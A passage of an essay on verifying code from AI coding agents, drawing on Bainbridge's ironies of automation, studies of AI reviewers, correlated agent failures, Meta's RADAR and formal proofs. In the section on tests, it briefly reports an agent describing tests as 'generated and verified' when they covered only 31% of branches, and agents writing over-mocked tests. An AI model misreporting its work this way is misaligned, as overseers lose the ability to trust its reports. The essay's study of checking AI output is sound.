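Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, a concern that applies even if no expert forgets anything. Most of today's expert reviewers similarly built their skills by writing code themselves. One senior engineer at Anthropic said he mainly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he had developed by doing software engineering "the hard way". He thought that earlier in his career he would have needed a lot of deliberate effort to keep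 improving instead of blindly accepting the AI's output.

The developers in METR's first trial had mostly learned their projects before coding agents arrived, so we can't infer from their checking times how long someone who has never written much code will need to check it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in the evidence: the data that companies and AI developers collect show people using skills they already have, but give much less evidence about whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

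If newcomers are not acquiring the skill and knowledge that checking needs, the effects will appear gradually, as the present experts retire or change jobs, and may look like an ordinary shortage of senior reviewers. Until then, a company can report a real saving that depends on training it no longer provides.

### Why losing some skills may not matter

Reviewing is a kind of practice. A developer who reads ten changes a day sees more code, and more ways of solving problems, than one who spends the day writing a single change. The small gap on code-reading questions in Shen and Tamkin's experiment is consistent with this, but the larger gap on debugging suggests that reading code is a poor substitute for getting stuck on a problem and solving it.

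An agent that fails often will also provide that practice. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plants, where operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Some of Anthropic's engineers questioned whether the skills they are losing are worth keeping. One said that his skills were certainly fading but could come back if necessary, and "I just don't need them anymore!" Others compared AI to earlier changes in programming. Programmers used to manage a computer's memory by hand, and most no longer know how, because modern languages do it for them.

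The comparison works for skills such as remembering exact syntax, which Shen and Tamkin left out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct such mistakes. It works less well for the skills used in checking. Programmers could forget how to manage memory because they hardly ever have to check whether the language has done it properly, but they still have to check what agents write. If that stops being necessary, they can safely lose the skill of checking too, but that possibility is not a reason to lose it now.

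### What practice would cost

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where this could not be done, she recommended practice on a simulator, which could be very primitive if it only had to teach the basic behaviour of the process. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to focus on general problem-solving strategies.

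Programmers can follow this advice fairly easily. Some of Anthropic's engineers do occasional tasks by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do them. A developer can also use an old version of her own codebase as a simulator, by choosing one that contained a serious bug and trying to find it. This avoids staging failures on the real system, which Bainbridge warned against.

Suppose the author in the earlier example does 20 tasks a week and saves 57 minutes on each, or 19 hours in total. She writes two of the tasks by hand, which gives up 1.9 hours of that saving. She also spends an hour a week hunting for old bugs and another hour on training. She still saves 15.1 hours, so the remedies use up about a fifth of the saving. Suppose also that without them her catch rate would fall as in the colonoscopy illustration, and the missed faults would take up 6 hours a week. The remedies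 would then save as much time as they use if they prevented about two-thirds of that fall.

The same routine is much harder to justify for the fast expert who writes each task in 60 minutes, checks the AI's version in 15, and so saves only 12. Over 20 tasks she saves 4 hours. If she writes two of them by hand, she loses only 24 minutes of that, but the exercises and training still take 2 hours, which leaves 1.6 hours.

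Better agents would give both developers less practice in their ordinary work, so they would need to set aside more time to practice, as Bainbridge predicted. But better agents also save more time. If the first developer's agent never needed repairs, she would save 75 minutes a task, or 25 hours a week. She could double all three kinds of practice and still save 16 hours a week, slightly more than with the worse agent.

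## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers can do the checking

Software can do some of the checking that takes up an expert's time and depends on her skill. For rare faults in industrial plants, Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". That doesn't fully answer her own question of who notices when an alarm fails, because the second alarm can fail too. She also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people instead of helping them.

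Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes two ways an automatic check on code can fail. The checker may fail to run properly on the right version of the code, or its verdicts may fail to separate good code from bad. Another program can often detect the first failure, for example by checking whether the tests ran. The second is harder to notice because everything appears to be working.

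### Tests that repeat the mistake

A computer can run thousands of tests without using anybody's time, but somebody still has to choose the inputs and know the right answers. If an agent does that as well as writing the code, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the agent takes this to mean more than £50:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
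    return 0 if total > 50 else 4

assert delivery_fee(50) == 4
assert delivery_fee(51) == 0
```

Both tests pass, and a customer who spends exactly £50 pays £4 for delivery. If a colleague later fixes the mistake by changing `>` to `>=`, the first test fails.

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by planting small faults in the code, one at a time, and counting how many make a test fail. In one group of projects in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by three coding agents caught between 65% and 75% of the planted faults on average, compared with 54% for tests written by people. But mutation testing assumes the existing code is correct. In the delivery example, it might change `>` to `>=`, which would fix the bug, and then give the tests credit for rejecting the correct program.

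Agents also write tests that avoid the difficult parts of a program. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that reported its tests as "generated and verified" when they covered only 31% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents rely heavily on mocks, stand-ins that return a fixed reply in place of a real component. A mock of the exchange-rate service that always replies at once won't show what happens when the connection fails. A tool can measure how many branches the tests cover, but a person usually has to judge whether a mock hides something important.

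Different agents can make the same mistake too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a first screen of 200 random tests. On a million more inputs, 21 of those 48 programs failed at least once. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

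Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

In each language, 419 of the million inputs made at least two programs fail. A fault that appears this rarely has a 92% chance of getting through 200 random tests, but less than a 2% chance of getting through 10,000. Running the extra tests takes hardly any human time if something supplies the right answers. Ron and colleagues had a carefully tested reference program for this, and did not ask agents to write their own reference programs. An agent that got the circles wrong in its program could easily get them wrong in its reference program too, and then even a million tests would not reveal the error.

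A team without a reference program can have several AI-written programs vote on each answer. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. One very bad program had produced more than half of all the failures, though, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller gain across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

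### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a change and comments on lines that may be wrong, often suggesting a correction. It can find faults that nobody thought to test for, but somebody still has to decide which of its comments are right.

In an early experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted faults. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the faults, and a review by GPT-4 did not raise that figure. They took 56 minutes on average with the AI review and 42 without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI reviews covered only 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers tended to look where the AI had pointed.

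Another part of the experiment is still relevant, even though GPT-4 is long out of date. Tufano and colleagues gave some reviewers a complete list of the planted faults and told them that an AI had produced it. These reviewers usually reported every fault, but they took 57 minutes on average because they still had to understand and check each comment. With an average of four planted faults per program, that was very roughly 14 minutes per fault found, compared with 21 for people working alone. Even a perfect AI reviewer may therefore improve a check without shortening it, at least until people trust it enough to stop checking the code themselves.

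In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the corrections that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But the AI reviewers suggested far more, so developers adopted about 14,600 corrections from AI and 14,500 from people.

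Developers left about five AI suggestions unused for every one they adopted. If each unused suggestion takes a minute to dismiss, one useful correction takes five extra minutes, which is well worth it for a serious bug but not for a clumsy variable name. Some of the unused suggestions still had value. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unused suggestions that somebody had replied to, and found that 29% were incorrect, while in another 24% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way.

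AI reviewers are known to raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. A human reviewer who gets forty comments on a correct change is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator facing the flashing lights.

Human reviewers also comment on different things than AI reviewers do. In Zhong and colleagues' data, over 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code, and 17% on agent-written code, were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. The answer to such a question can show that the whole change is a mistake, even if every line works.

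### When an agent reviews its own code

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies worry about agents reviewing their own work.

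In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. At these organisations AI review mostly adds to human review, so it saves time only if it shortens the human part.

A model other than the one that wrote the code should make a better reviewer if it makes different mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Two separate reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by it and one by an OpenAI model found 57%. This is fairly weak evidence that mixing models helps, because two reviews by the OpenAI model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the OpenAI model may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also had to discard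 some records of uncertain origin.

The benefit of a second model may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Better models also make fewer errors, so a team may still miss fewer faults overall. But a second AI review may not catch most of what the first one missed.

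### Why people who use AI review still struggle to keep up

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. None of their four measures of using or encountering AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and developers who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. If AI review saved reviewers a lot of time, one might expect the people who use it most to have the least difficulty.

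AI review could still be useful despite this, because developers with the most code to review have the most reason to use it. Suppose one developer reviews 10 changes a week without AI, at 30 minutes each. Her colleague reviews 40 and uses AI to cut the time to 20 minutes each. He spends more than 13 hours a week on reviews and she spends 5, so he will probably report more difficulty, even though he would need 20 hours without AI. One interviewee built his own review agent because he realised that he could be spending eight hours a day on reviews.

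The researchers also had few non-users for comparison, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 68% thought it had made their reviews faster, 11% thought it had made them slower, and 78% thought it had improved their reviews. These are impressions, and the developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about their own speed. Respondents also reported problems that arose at least half the time: 54% said AI comments missed some important issues, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

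AI review may help more if it happens earlier. When Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to the review process had helped most, they most often chose having authors check their own code, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague. The author, who knows the task, then dismisses the AI's false alarms.

### Changes that skip the reviewer

Meta has gone further and lets some changes through without waiting for a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that applies several checks in turn. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code. A statistical model estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious failure in a live product. An AI reviewer then reads the change and can approve it only if everything in it belongs to a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code. A change that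 fails any check goes to a person.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Meta's engineers reverted the changes it reviewed about a third as often as other changes, and serious incidents were a fiftieth as common among them. If a person would have spent 15 minutes reviewing each merged change, RADAR has saved up to about 83,000 hours, though people reviewed some of the changes after merging.

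RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these changes would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Each of the remaining changes is then about a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as one of the riskiest. Selection could therefore explain much of the difference. This makes the difference weak evidence that AI reviews code better than people do, but Meta only needs to show that a person's time is better spent on other changes. Its experts also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

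Osmani's lighter checks for low-risk changes would require sorting changes by risk. Meta's statistical model does much of this sorting, but people still choose the threshold, list the sensitive code and review the changes the system rejects.

Meta also has a partial answer to Bainbridge's question about the broken alarm. Its coding agent follows standard instructions for particular kinds of change, such as replacing an outdated function. A change can skip human review only if the instructions behind it have caused no serious incident in the previous 60 days. This works for faults that somebody notices and traces back to the change, but it would not help with a fault that slowly corrupted old records for a year before anyone looked at them.

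### Proving that code is correct

Formal proof can establish much more about a program than tests or AI review can. A specification states in exact logical terms what the program must do for every possible input, and a proof shows step by step that the program does it. An AI can write both the program and the proof. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. It rejects the proof if any step fails this check, even if the error looks plausible.

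The kernel could itself contain a fault, but it is small enough for experts to study closely. Anyone who doubts it can also check the proof with a kernel written by someone else. Proofs therefore come closer than tests or AI reviewers to solving the problem of the broken alarm.

What the kernel can't do is judge whether the specification asks for the right thing. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. This program meets the specification:

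```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has nothing out of order, so the kernel would accept a proof that the program is correct. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Adding that requirement takes some care, as the table shows for the list 3, 1, 3.

| The result must ... | A wrong result that is still allowed |
|---|---|
| be in ascending order | An empty list |
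| also have the same length as the original | 7, 7, 7 |
| also contain only numbers from the original | 1, 1, 1 |
| also contain each number as often as the original does | None |

A reader could easily approve the first version, because she knows what sorting means and fills in what is missing without noticing. Even the last version sets no limit on how long the program can take.

Most software is harder to specify than a sorting function. A specification for the shop might require a customer's total to equal the sum of the prices of her orders. An agent could prove that its program does this, and the program would still add prices in pence to prices in pounds. Ron and colleagues found a subtler problem in the specification for the missile program, which left unclear which of two ways of measuring an angle a program should use. Both ways give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the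 specification also required programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, and under that rule the results sometimes differed. A proof would have shown that a program followed one reading of the specification, but not that this reading was the intended one.

Even so, computers can check proofs of very difficult results. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted a central hypothesis of theoretical computer science in October, with a proof checked in Lean, a widely used proof system. *The Record* reported in December that Anthropic's new results on cryptography also had Lean-checked proofs. People did not have to verify every step, but they still had to check that the formal statements meant what was intended.

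The time a programmer saves depends mainly on how long the specification takes. In the earlier example of a 120-minute task, she spends 15 minutes on prompting and waiting. Suppose the agent keeps working until the kernel accepts its proof while she does something else, and she no longer reads or repairs the code. She saves 105 minutes minus the time she spends writing and checking the specification. If writing and checking it takes less than 48 minutes, she saves more than the 57 minutes she saved when she read the code herself.

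Specifying a sort takes a few minutes, so the reviewer would save a lot of time. A pricing rule with thirty exceptions might take longer to specify than to program. But a team can reuse the specification whenever an agent rewrites the code, so it could reasonably spend days specifying a payment system that it expects to keep changing for years.

### What is left for people

Machines seem to be taking over the search for errors in individual lines faster than they are taking over decisions about what the code should do. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half also said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

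This work can replace some of the checking time without using up the whole saving. Suppose the author spends 20 minutes of her 30-minute check looking for errors in the code and 10 minutes considering whether the change does what the team needs. If machines do all of the first part, her saving rises from 57 minutes to 77. If she then has to spend twice as long on the second part, she still saves 67 minutes. For a vague request such as "make the checkout less confusing", the second part might take her an hour, and automating the first would help much less.

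Several of Bainbridge's claims apply here too. The tasks left to people are again the ones nobody knew how to automate, and they may become harder without the easy ones, because reading code line by line is one way to find out what a change is for. Lost context also matters more. An agent can check a specification for contradictions, but it can't account for the old prices in pence if nobody has written them down. In the survey, 40% of developers said their teams were writing down more of this knowledge, and many rated it among the most helpful steps they had taken. If a developer still rereads every line after it has passed the tests, the AI reviewer and the kernel, she also brings back the duplicate work.

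The developer is better placed than the operator to judge a system that performs better than she does. The operator might have no standard to judge it by, but the developer can ask the people who run the shop. It is up to them whether a customer who spends exactly £50 should get free delivery, however capable the AI is.

Bainbridge also passed on a suggestion that she called "ironic but sensible". Operators should get the most important readings from instruments wired directly to the plant, and use computer displays only for the detail, so that a computer failure doesn't hide both. An expert on a software team could similarly write a few tests by hand for the most important behaviour before the agent starts. If writing ten such tests took two hours and the agent then changed the code a hundred times, the expert would have spent just over a minute per change. One test might add up the orders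 of a customer who first bought something in 2018, but the expert would think to write it only if she still remembered why that date matters.
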